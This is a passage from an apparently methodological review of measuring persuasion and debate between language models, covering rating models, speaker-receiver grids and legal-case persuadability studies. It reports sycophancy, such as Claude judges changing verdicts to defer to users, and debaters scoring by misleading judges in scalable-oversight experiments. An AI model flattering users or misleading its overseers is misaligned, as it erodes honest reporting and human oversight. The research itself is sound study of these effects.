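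It probably matters little that the debaters had only one turn. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticised it, and removing the later rounds made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy. The paper also offers a possible reason why the advantage varies between tasks. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. On this account, the right answer gains from debate only when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't know but can verify. Hiding a story from the judge guarantees this, but an ordinary exam question does not. The explanation is still tentative because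 it rests on only five pairings.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated judges and debaters as opponents, so a debater gained points by misleading the judge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common falsehoods, judges' ratings rose with their general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar on the reading task that Khan and colleagues had used. If stronger debaters had helped the right answer more than the wrong one, their ratings should have fallen, so these results are some evidence against this. However, Engels and colleagues ordered the models by general ability, not by how persuasive they were.

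Other recent work has reused the measures without testing this point. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the swapped win rate and the accuracy between identical debaters, on the same reading benchmark. Carro and colleagues couldn't estimate a correct-answer advantage because their questions had no right answers. But their results show that the Elo equation can describe newer models. The 97.8-point gap between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 predicts a 63.7% win rate for o3, compared with a published rate of 61%. The least accurate of the six predictions was for o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 75.9% compared with a published 80%.

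### Why ratings shrink when the judge can see the truth

Kenton and colleagues' debaters had closer ratings on questions that the judge could attempt unaided, but that does not mean that they were closer in skill. An explicit term for truth shows why. Let g be the difference in skill between debaters A and B, and let t be the advantage that comes from having the right answer. Then

log-odds that A wins = g + t when A is right,

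log-odds that A wins = g − t when A is wrong.

The term t covers everything that favours the right answer regardless of who defends it, such as the judge's own knowledge or the better evidence on that side. In this simple version, t is the same for every debater and question. It is the correct-answer advantage, expressed in units of skill instead of points.

The next table sets the skill gap at 0.5, which is a true lead of 87 points, and varies t.

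| Truth term | A wins when right | A wins when wrong | Swapped win rate | Apparent lead | Judge accuracy between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 87 points | 50.0% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 69 points | 73.1% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 18.2% | 55.3% | 37 points | 88.1% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 7.6% | 52.3% | 16 points | 95.3% |

Swapping keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the measured margin, as in the earlier example of lopsided answers. The true lead of 87 points appears as 69 when the truth term is 1 and as 16 when it is 3.

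For small gaps, the shrinkage has a simple formula. If p is the judge's accuracy in debates between equals, then

apparent gap ≈ true gap × 4p(1 − p).

An accuracy of 76% shrinks gaps by about 27%, and an accuracy of 90% shrinks them by 64%. The formula underestimates this shrinkage when some questions are easier than others. If the right answer is obvious on half the questions and impossible to tell on the rest, overall accuracy is 75%. The formula then predicts that a quarter of the gap will disappear, but half of it does.

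A better correction uses only the questions on which one debater won from both sides. Under the model, the ratio of A's double wins to B's is e^(2g), whatever the truth term, even if that term differs from question to question. Half the natural logarithm of this ratio therefore estimates the true skill gap, g. With a truth term of 3, a true gap of 0.5 and 291 questions, A would win about 21 questions from both sides and B about eight. Half the logarithm of 21/8 is 0.48, close to the true gap.

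The halving is essential because dropping the split questions and putting the remaining win rate straight into the Elo equation gives a gap twice as large as it should be. Carro and colleagues' published win rates probably leave out ties, and their ratings match those win rates closely, so the ratings may exaggerate the differences between the four models. Counting a split as half a win for each debater instead gives the ordinary swapped win rate, with its shrinkage.

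The arithmetic does not require t to be related to truth. Any fixed preference the judge has for one answer has the same effect, including the strong preferences of the judge used by Carro and colleagues.

### The same debates with another judge

Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges spread the debaters' ratings further apart. One might expect the opposite, since a more capable judge can see the truth more often. In one match, three judges read the same transcripts of Claude 2.1, using both drafts and criticism, debating GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts.

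| Judge | Claude 2.1's win rate | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 72.5% | 168 points |
| Claude 2.1 | 64.3% | 102 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.7% | 68 points |

The likely reason is that a better judge is also better at telling a good argument from a bad one, which multiplies the skill gap. When the story is hidden, the judge can't work out the answer alone, so this effect can dominate. When the judge can work out the answer alone, the truth term may outweigh this effect. A stronger judge can therefore widen or narrow the gaps between ratings, depending on the task.

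*Humans Correct Their Judgments* illustrates how large the second effect could be. After debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people were right 57.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time. If both were equally sensitive to skill, an 87-point lead between two debaters would appear as about 85 points with the people judging and about 30 with GPT-5.2. (The comparison is rough, because the study deliberately included many people who began with a false belief about the topic.)

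Judges can also rank the debaters differently. Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts came fourth of 20 when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4-Turbo had also picked which drafts to use, so the debater's arguments were the ones GPT-4-Turbo preferred. If so, part of that debater's rating reflected skill at persuading GPT-4-Turbo in particular.

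The difference may be larger between models and people. Claude 2.1 with four drafts had a rating of 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts had −60. That 139-point gap implies a win rate of 69% for Claude 2.1. But the two models did about equally well when Khan and colleagues tested them with human judges, in 519 judgements. The researchers concluded that people and language models probably differ in what persuades them. The evidence is indirect, because people judged each model debating a copy of itself or acting as a consultant, not the two models debating each other. Accuracy in debates between copies measures the correct-answer advantage, which can be the same for two debaters even if one is much more skilled. The similar results in consultancy are more relevant, but a consultant has no opponent.

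*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compares people and models more directly, using arguments instead of debaters. Twelve open-weight models chose the better argument in each pair, and the paper builds Bradley-Terry rankings from their choices. The rankings from the best model, Llama-70B, correlated with the human rankings at only 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. Random variation in the models explains little of the disagreement, since repeated runs gave different labels in fewer than 8% of cases. Some of it may come from the human judgments, since only one person judged each pair.

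### Judges that favour their own family

A judge might also prefer arguments written by its own model family. Kenton and colleagues suspected this because both of their Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest. But GPT-3.5 may have argued badly, and judges from a single family can't rule that out. Khan and colleagues, whose judges came from two families, saw no clear sign of the bias. For example, their GPT-4-Turbo judge ranked the Claude 2.1 debater with 16 drafts higher than the Claude 2.1 judge did.

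To detect the bias, researchers need judges from several model families to read the same transcripts, so they can check whether debaters do better with judges from their own family. In Carro and colleagues' tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 came second and the only judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the bias could have raised Sonnet 4's rating by an unknown amount. Swapping which answer each debater defends does not remove the bias, because a debater would benefit from it on either side.

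### Opponents and cycles

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the rating gap between two debaters would not depend on which opponents they had faced, apart from chance. It does depend on them when results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The best-fitting ratings are then equal, which implies a 50% chance of winning every match. If an exact copy of B joins the tournament, A has a second easy opponent and C a second hard one, so A's rating ends up 35 points above C's, even though C still beats A 60% of the time.

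This matters for language models because pools often contain many versions of the same model. Seven of Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo. There were nine sets of three debaters in which every pair met, and none formed a cycle under any of the three judges. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets. But most of the nine sets contained versions of a single model, which differ mainly in how many drafts or criticisms they used. Cycles are more likely among debaters with different styles of argument, and in a Swiss tournament few sets of three such debaters all meet each other. A round robin, in which every debater meets every other, makes it possible to look for cycles among them.

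### How precise is a rating?

Khan and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their ratings by bootstrapping with 1,000 repetitions, and Kenton and colleagues used 500. In each repetition, the researcher draws a random sample from the data, with replacement, and refits the ratings. The spread of the results indicates how much the ratings would vary in a new experiment.

Resampling should draw whole questions, each with both assignments of the answers and every match that used it, because the two debates on a question are not independent. When the judge nearly always sides with the truth, a debater that wins from one side will usually lose from the other, so its average over the two debates varies less than the average of two independent results. With a truth term of 3 and 291 questions, treating the debates as independent gives A's apparent 16-point lead a margin of error of about ±28 points.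 Keeping the pairs together reduces the margin to about ±13, just enough to show that A is ahead. In other cases, resampling separate debates makes the ratings look too precise, because one unusual story can affect a debater's results against all its opponents.

Even with the right method, measuring a debater's lead takes more questions when the truth is visible. With a truth term of 3, it takes about five times as many questions as with a truth term of zero to reach the same precision relative to the size of the lead.

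Researchers should also report an interval for the difference between two debaters, not just for each rating. If one debater's rating is fixed at zero, that rating has no uncertainty, and chance variation in the debater's results shifts all the other ratings together. Two other debaters may then have wide, overlapping intervals even though the gap between them is well established. Elasky and colleagues applied the same principle when they compared formats by resampling paired results on the same questions.

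A significance test on the whole tournament is less informative. Carro and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model fit better than a coin flip (p < 10⁻¹⁶), which shows that the debaters were not all equal, but one number may still describe each of them poorly. Resampling questions accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. In the match with three judges, the implied lead ranged from 68 to 168 points on identical transcripts, depending on the judge, and an interval computed from one judge's verdicts would not include that variation.

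## Is the speaker persuasive, or is the listener easily moved?

When two models try to persuade each other, each faces a different listener. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) measured how far nine small open-weight models moved one another's beliefs about propaganda claims from the war in Ukraine. On a scale where zero means no change, arguments by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B moved Phi-3-mini by 0.26 on average, while arguments by Phi-3-mini moved DeepSeek by only 0.04. DeepSeek might be much more persuasive, or Phi-3 might yield to anyone. Pairing them with other models can settle which explanation is right, whereas more conversations between these two would not.

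### The speaker-receiver grid

Suppose every model in a set speaks to every model in the set, and write yᵢⱼ for how far speaker i moves receiver j. Then

yᵢⱼ = m + sᵢ + rⱼ + pᵢⱼ,

where m is the average of the whole grid. The speaker effect sᵢ is how much more than average speaker i moves receivers in general, and the receiver effect rⱼ is the susceptibility of receiver j. The pair effect pᵢⱼ is whatever remains, for example because i's style happens to work especially well on j. Speaker effects average zero across the grid, as do receiver effects, and pair effects average zero in every row and column.

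With only models A and B, the gap between the two scores is

y_AB − y_BA = (s_A − s_B) + (r_B − r_A) + (p_AB − p_BA).

That is one number for three unknown differences, so endless combinations of skill and susceptibility fit it equally well.

Psychologists apply the same equation to people and call it the social relations model. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, describes it as a two-way random effects model with actor, partner and relationship effects. In persuasion, the speaker is the actor and the receiver is the partner. Kenny treats the people in a study as a sample from a population and asks how much actors vary, not how high a particular actor scores. Someone choosing between named language models wants the individual effects instead. Someone making a claim about language models in general needs the variances and a reasonable sample of models. Roy's sample did not meet that standard,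 because four of the nine models came from the Qwen1.5 family.

In *Social Relations Modeling Information* (1998), Kenny says that the measure should be an interval scale, such as a seven-point rating, rather than a yes or no. Whether a listener flips on a single question is a yes or no. A flip rate over many questions is closer to an interval scale, but it can't exceed 100%, so differences between speakers shrink when the listener nearly always yields. Fitting the social relations model to the log-odds of a flip reduces this problem.

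### A worked example

Each of three models tries to talk the other two, and a fresh copy of itself, out of correct answers to the same questions. The table gives invented flip rates, in percent.

| Speaker | A receives | B receives | C receives | Average | Speaker effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 52 | 38 | 36 | −4 |
| B | 25 | 68 | 45 | 46 | +6 |
| C | 17 | 60 | 37 | 38 | −2 |
| Average | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 | |
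| Receiver effect | −20 | +20 | 0 | | |

A changes 52% of B's answers and B changes 25% of A's, so A looks twice as persuasive. Yet B is the best speaker against every receiver, including A. The 27-point gap consists of 40 points from B's greater susceptibility, minus 10 because B is the better speaker, minus 3 from pair effects. (The additive part of the model predicts 40 − 4 + 20 = 56 for A speaking to B. The actual figure is 52, so that pair effect is −4.)

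Receivers account for 92% of the variation in this grid and speakers for 6%. In the real grid by Nikeghbal and colleagues, about 11% of the variation came from neither and reflected chance or effects specific to particular speaker-receiver pairs. One figure per cell isn't enough to separate pair effects from chance. A second batch of questions or a repeat of the whole grid would show which pair effects recur.

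Many experiments leave out the cells in which a model speaks to itself, and simple averages can then mislead. B's average no longer includes the most easily persuaded listener, which is B itself. The row averages become 45 for A, 35 for B and 38.5 for C, which puts B last even though it is the best speaker. Fitting the equation to the six remaining cells puts B ten points ahead of A again.

The grid also needs separate versions for right and wrong target answers, because a receiver that is easily persuaded may still be good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

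### Why DeepSeek moved Phi-3

Roy gave the models personas, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher in Germany. The speaker wrote one argument for or against a claim. Before and after reading it, the receiver faced five differently worded questions about the claim, and Roy converted the probabilities it gave to the possible answers into five scores between 0 and 1. After scaling each set of scores to add up to 1, Roy compared them by their Jensen-Shannon divergence,

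JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½ (P + Q).

P is the set of scores before the argument, Q is the set after it, and M is their midpoint. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For P and M, it is Σ P log(P / M).

The rest of the grid explains the gap between 0.26 and 0.04. Speakers typically moved Phi-3 by 0.23 to 0.26 and DeepSeek by 0.03 to 0.05. Even Qwen1.5-4B, which ranked seventh of nine as a speaker, moved Phi-3 by 0.25. Phi-3 ranked third as a speaker, above DeepSeek in fifth. Averages ranged only from about 0.12 to 0.15 across speakers, but from 0.04 to 0.25 across receivers.

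Phi-3 and Mistral-Nemo seem to be easily moved in general. Roy also suggests that they are especially receptive to their own style of argument, because each moved itself by 0.25, but other speakers moved them about as far. The published rankings give little support to another suggestion, that persuasive models tend to be easy to persuade. The correlation between the two is only about 0.2, which could easily arise by chance with nine models, and Llama-3.1-8B ranked second as a speaker but was the third hardest to move.

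A small receiver effect may mean that the model made little use of what it read, rather than that it resisted persuasion. This may be true of Qwen1.5-1.8B, which was the second hardest model to move but flagged almost nothing under any condition when Roy used it to judge whether texts were biased. A large effect is ambiguous too. The divergence has no direction, so an argument that moved the receiver away from its conclusion would also count as persuasion. Roy compared an argument with no argument rather than with neutral text, so Phi-3's probabilities may shift when any text precedes the question.

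The size of the numbers is also puzzling. The thesis illustrates a complete reversal of belief with two sets of scores. By the formula above, the divergence between them is 0.17 with natural logarithms or 0.24 with base 2. An average of 0.26 would then mean that a typical argument did more than reverse Phi-3's view. Perhaps the code returned the square root of the divergence, as some software does. The contrast between receivers would remain in that case, but it would be unwise to say that DeepSeek moved Phi-3 "six times as far".

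### Dividing by the room to move

A receiver's score also depends on how far it could have moved. Bozdag and colleagues addressed this by testing models in a grid of speakers and receivers, with five models playing both roles in the longer conversations. The receiver first gave its view of a claim and rated its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The speaker then argued for the claim in up to four messages, and the receiver gave a final rating. For each claim, a given receiver started with the same message and rating for every speaker. The study used 961 claims on matters of opinion and 817 false answers to factual questions.

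Bozdag and colleagues divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction:

- (end − start) / (5 − start) if agreement rose,
- (end − start) / (start − 1) if it fell.

A model's average as speaker is its effectiveness and its average as receiver is its susceptibility.

| Start | End | Raw change | Normalised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +1 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 | +0.67 |
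| 4 | 5 | +1 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 |

Without the division, a receiver that starts at 4 would look resistant because it can rise by only one point. Dividing flips by the cases in which a flip was possible corrects for the same problem. But the normalised score depends on a judgment about what counts as a big change. A receiver that goes from 2 to 4 has switched sides, yet it scores lower than one that goes from 4 to 5, which already agreed and now agrees completely.

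Normalisation also turns instability into apparent persuasion. Suppose a receiver starts at 4 and drifts up or down by one point equally often, whatever the speaker writes. Its average raw change is zero, but its average normalised change is (1 − 0.33) / 2, or +0.33. With the same drift from 2, the average is −0.33. Bozdag and colleagues checked stability by asking for each opinion five more times. Llama-3.1-8B's opening ratings differed from the average of the repeats by 1.13 points, and those of the other four models by 0.31 to 0.51. Average starting points also differed, from 2.94 for Claude 3 Haiku to 3.41 for Llama-3.3-70B. A one-point rise from those averages would use up 49% of the available room for Claude 3 Haiku and 63% for Llama-3.3-70B. The raw changes, which Bozdag and colleagues also published, are therefore useful.

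Bozdag and colleagues found fairly steady speaker effects. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were the most persuasive models for both opinions and false claims, outperforming Claude 3 Haiku by about 30%. Susceptibility varied more with the kind of claim and the length of the conversation. GPT-4o was comparatively hard to persuade after a single argument about an opinion, but in longer conversations it was more susceptible than GPT-4o-mini. Both GPT models were far less susceptible to false claims than the other models. An analysis may therefore need to estimate a separate receiver effect for each kind of claim and length of conversation. When the researchers later added newer models, o4-mini was both the most persuasive speaker and the least susceptible receiver, which is further evidence against a general link between persuading and being persuaded.

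### Receivers with and without a view

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* examined whether a speaker's advantage depends on the receiver's starting point. Three speakers argued with 13 receivers about topics on which the receiver had either stayed neutral or taken a side in an earlier conversation. When the receiver had taken a side, the speaker argued for the opposite one. The table shows how often the receiver ended up on the speaker's side.

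| Speaker | Receiver neutral at first | Receiver already held a view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3% | 58.6% |
| Gap between strongest and weakest | 6.3 points | 12.4 points |

The study concludes that a speaker's capability matters mainly when it has to change an existing opinion. This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. Each speaker had 110 conversations with neutral receivers and about 200 with committed ones. The gap between Opus and Sabiazinho-4 was 6.1 points wider with committed receivers, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±14 points, assuming the conversations are independent. Part of the difference also comes from the scale, because the success rates of speakers that already succeed 80% of the time have little room to differ. In terms of odds, Opus's advantage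 was a factor of 1.5 with neutral receivers and 1.7 with committed ones, an increase well short of doubling.

The classification of receivers was also noisy. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the receiver's classification matched only 79% of the time. Some receivers classified as committed would presumably have been classified as neutral on another run, which would blur any real difference between the two groups.

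Differences between receivers were much larger than either gap. Opus persuaded Mistral Large 3 in 94% of the committed cases, and Haiku persuaded it in 61%. All three speakers had similarly low success with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2, persuading these receivers in only 6% to 27% of cases. The gap between a strong and a weak speaker therefore depends heavily on which receivers are in the pool.

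### Models that reason before they answer

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, used a grid to study models that write out their reasoning before answering. They tested seven models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which made ten speakers and ten receivers. The speaker argued for a fixed wrong option on MMLU questions that the receiver had answered correctly.

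Showing the receiver the speaker's reasoning as well as its argument raised the flip rate by 21 points on average. When the reasoning stayed hidden, turning it on lowered the speaker's average success by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. So reasoning did not reliably help a speaker write a better argument, and the gain came from showing the receiver the additional text.

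Reasoning helped receivers keep their correct answers, lowering their flip rates by an average of 3.4 points when the speaker's reasoning was hidden and 10.4 points when it was visible. Across all speaker-receiver pairs, weaker receivers were easier to persuade, while the speaker's general ability made little difference.

The receivers' accuracy still affects this comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly, so a stronger receiver was probably tested on harder questions. That would make strong models look more susceptible than they are, and the true difference between weak and strong receivers may be larger. Limiting the grid to questions that every receiver got right would remove the problem but leave mostly easy questions. The right answer was also always option A and the target always option D, so a model biased toward A would seem resistant.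 Swapping the two options changed the flip rates but preserved the overall pattern.

The evidence that reasoning protects receivers is weaker on matters of opinion. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of that experiment using the five-point scale and dividing each receiver's shift by the room it had to move.

| Speaker | Qwen2.5-7B receives | Hunyuan receives, reasoning on | Hunyuan receives, reasoning off |
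|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Hunyuan, reasoning on | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hunyuan, reasoning off | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Reasoning lowered Hunyuan's score from 0.87 to 0.53 against the speaker in the top row, which the paper cites as a sign that reasoning makes Hunyuan more resistant. Against the other three speakers, it lowered the score by only 0.04, 0.03 and 0. The row and column averages predict 0.69 for the cell that contains 0.53. Much of the apparent resistance is therefore specific to one pair of models or due to chance.

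### Ratings, choices and probabilities

To measure persuasion in these grids, Bozdag and colleagues used the receiver's own rating, Zhao and colleagues mainly used the option the receiver chose, and Roy used the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

Ratings and choices usually agree on matters of opinion. Bozdag and colleagues asked receivers to pick a written statement of their position after the conversation, and on these topics their choices were on the same side as their ratings at least 92% of the time for all five models. For false claims, agreement was 98% for GPT-4o-mini and 92% for GPT-4o, but only 72% for Claude 3 Haiku and 69% for Llama-3.3-70B. In one conversation, Llama-3.3-70B reported complete support for the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, although it wrote only that the claim is a useful teaching aid when presented as a joke and followed by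 the facts.

Mismatches like this distort the comparison between receivers because they are more common in some models than in others. Llama-3.3-70B may have appeared more susceptible to misinformation than GPT-4o partly because of how it used the scale. Mismatches can also distort measurements of how persuasive a speaker is. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes abandoned the false claim it was supposed to defend and adopted the receiver's view. The receiver then reported agreement with what Haiku was now arguing, and Haiku got credit for persuading it. Bozdag and colleagues found that agreement fell sharply when they reminded receivers of the original claim before the final rating.

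In a stricter test, receivers had to answer the factual question itself, with the true answer among the options. Depending on the model, they chose the false answer they had supposedly accepted in 64% to 78% of cases, which appear to include only conversations that ended with a rating of 4 or 5. In the other 22% to 36%, the reported persuasion did not carry over to the answer.

A large shift in the receiver's probabilities can leave its choice unchanged, while a tiny one can flip it, even when both are measured accurately. Suppose there are two possible answers. If the probability of one falls from 90% to 60%, it remains the more likely choice. If it falls from 51% to 49%, the choice flips, although the Jensen-Shannon divergence is over 300 times smaller. Probabilities therefore capture influence that a flip rate misses, and the flip rate measures how often the choice changed. If a model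 reasons before answering, probabilities taken before the reasoning may also differ from its final answer. An experimenter with access to the probabilities should record them along with the choices, for the same options and at the same point in the exchange.

Asking a model to rate arguments can't replace measuring how a receiver responds to them. When Bozdag and colleagues asked three models which of two arguments had persuaded people more, the models chose correctly 49% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

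### What a single fixed receiver hides

Testing every speaker on the same receiver requires fewer tests than using several receivers, and it prevents differences in susceptibility from favouring one speaker. But each speaker's score then combines its speaker effect with its pair effect for that receiver. In the worked example, A scores slightly higher than C when A is the only receiver, but eight points lower when B is the only receiver.

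A receiver that yields to almost every speaker, or to almost none, can also hide the differences between speakers. In the five-point test by Zhao and colleagues, all four speakers scored between 0.90 and 0.93 against Qwen2.5-7B. In Roy's grid, DeepSeek barely moved for any speaker. A pilot run can identify receivers that yield to some arguments and not others. These receivers best separate speakers.

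A finding about what makes an argument persuasive may also depend on the receiver. Zhao and colleagues replaced the visible reasoning of one speaker, Hunyuan-7B, with other text and showed the result to one receiver, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Text shown with the argument | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The speaker's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of equal length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of equal length | 61.6% |
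| The conclusion, repeated to equal length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the receiver, most of the benefit of visible reasoning came from its length. Content also mattered, because another model's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning at all, perhaps because it contradicted the answer the speaker was defending. But Qwen2.5-7B also changed its answer in response to random tokens, so it may just be easily confused. Only tests on more receivers can show whether padding is persuasive in general or Qwen2.5-7B is unusually sensitive to it.

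Adding receivers helps less if they resemble one another. Roy found that Qwen1.5-7B's influence collapsed against receivers from its own family, while Mistral-Nemo kept a moderate influence over them. Four of the nine receivers were Qwen models, which lowered Qwen1.5-7B's average and helped put it last among the speakers. It might have ranked higher with the same arguments if only one receiver had been a Qwen model.

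## Can accuracy be removed by using questions with no right answer?

Assigned answers stop a model from arguing for the right side more often than its opponent, but the right side can still be easier to defend. Contested questions seem to solve both problems, because no speaker can gain by being correct if a question has no correct answer. The experiment would also need fewer questions, because every disagreement could count towards the same flip rate instead of being sorted by who was right.

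Some supposedly contested questions have right answers. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* covers 38 topics. Most are political, philosophical or economic, but six concern settled science, including whether vaccines are safe and whether the Earth is flat. A speaker that argues for a round Earth has the advantage of being right, and a score averaged over all 38 topics includes some of that advantage.

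### What takes the place of accuracy

On questions with no right answer, popularity can give A the same false lead that accuracy gave it in the first worked example. Suppose A holds the more popular side on 80% of questions and B on 60%. If receivers yield to popular and unpopular sides as often as they yielded to right and wrong answers in that example, A again looks 13.6 points more persuasive than B. Models trained on similar text probably share many opinions, so a model with conventional views may look like a skilled persuader.

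The receiver's own leaning matters too. The judge used by Carro and colleagues usually picked the same side of a question no matter who argued for it. An experimenter can measure this leaning beforehand, but the result depends on the method. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy*, models sided with whichever user they were talking to at a median rate of 50% when the user asked for their opinion and 79% when the user argued without asking. So a model that seems to have a firm view when asked directly may give it up easily in an argument.

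One side may also be easier to defend, for example because a legal precedent supports it. Having the debaters swap sides gives both of them all these advantages equally, but lopsided questions still hide differences in skill.

### Fifteen cases that divided the courts

Suttle and Lillis took contested questions from the law in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (first published in April 2026 and since extended). They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They reasoned that if senior judges disagreed about a case, competent lawyers could defend either outcome.

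GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both parties in every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments. The judges were 20 model set-ups, which ranged from GPT-5.1 to small open-weight models and used different amounts of reasoning. For each trial, the researchers drew a case at random, drew one argument for each party, each by a different advocate, and gave all 20 judges the same prompt.

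They measured a judge's persuadability by a pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. This is the distance between the winner's success rate and 50%, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen party, so a consistent lead must come from its arguments. Averaging over the six pairs of advocates gives the judge's overall score.

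Overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average. In each judge's most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the better advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

These scores are slightly too high because the formula counts a chance lead for either advocate as persuadability. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would score about 0.04 instead of zero. Having the advocates swap sides in every trial would have reduced this noise.

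The judge models leaned clearly towards one verdict even in cases that had divided the courts. When they decided the same case repeatedly without reading any arguments, 18 of the 20 gave their usual verdict at least 83% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time.

### One argument or two

A judge can get a low score because it relies on its own reading of the case or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis also ran one-sided trials. The judge first decided a case without arguments, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against. In one version the argument came in a new prompt, and in the other it followed the judge's earlier verdict in the same conversation.

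| Judge | Better advocate's win rate, two-sided | Verdict changed, fresh prompt | Verdict changed, earlier verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 11% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 93% | 69% |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the one-sided trials.) The first five judges look almost the same in two-sided trials, but a single opposing argument in a fresh prompt changed 7% of one judge's verdicts and 86% of another's.

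A simple model shows how this can happen. Let l be the strength of the judge's leaning towards one party, k the pull that any argument exerts on the judge, and q the extra pull from an argument's quality. In a one-sided trial,

log-odds of changing the verdict = k + q − l.

In a two-sided trial, where argument 1 supports the party that the judge did not favour,

log-odds that argument 1 wins = (k + q₁) − (k + q₂) − l = q₁ − q₂ − l.

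The judge's general tendency to yield to any argument, k, cancels out because it pulls the judge equally hard in both directions. The better advocate therefore gains only if the judge can detect a difference in quality. Suppose one judge detects a quality gap of 1 and has a leaning of 2 toward one party, while another detects a gap of only 0.45 and has no leaning. If the better advocate argues for each party equally often, it wins 61% of the time with either judge.

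Suttle and Lillis conclude that the smallest models scored low in two-sided trials because they struggled to compare arguments, while the larger ones relied more on their own judgment. There is good evidence for this explanation in the case of GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, since reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its verdict in 58% of trials, making it no more consistent than chance. The explanation fits Qwen3-8B less well, because that model clearly preferred one party in 9 to 11 of the 15 cases.

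The verdicts given without arguments can serve as a rough no-peer control. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs without arguments could differ in up to 15% of trials (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Its one-sided rates of 7% and 10% are therefore not evidence that the arguments persuaded it. For Magistral Small, the same calculation gives up to 41%, far below the observed 86%.

One-sided trials also measure deference to a user. All four Claude set-ups changed their verdicts 31 to 59 percentage points more often when the conversation included their earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, since the argument then looks like an objection from the user. In a two-sided trial, the user doesn't take a side, so the judge has no single position to defer to.

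### Legal content, style and expert opinion

GPT-5.1 might have won because it made better legal points or because it wrote more convincingly. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write half of their arguments after reading a summary of the points the parties had made in court. If content mattered most, the summaries should have helped the weaker advocates more and narrowed the gaps between advocates. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of these drops was statistically significant.

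In a more direct test, an advocate that had read the summary argued against a copy of itself that had not. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 served as advocates, and four models served as judges. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with an average win rate of 61% for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1. Suttle and Lillis calculate a 0.0039 probability of this happening by chance, but they treat the match-ups as independent, although these involve only two advocates and the same 15 cases. Still, the results suggest that legal content has some effect, especially for the weaker advocate, which may miss good points unless it is given them.

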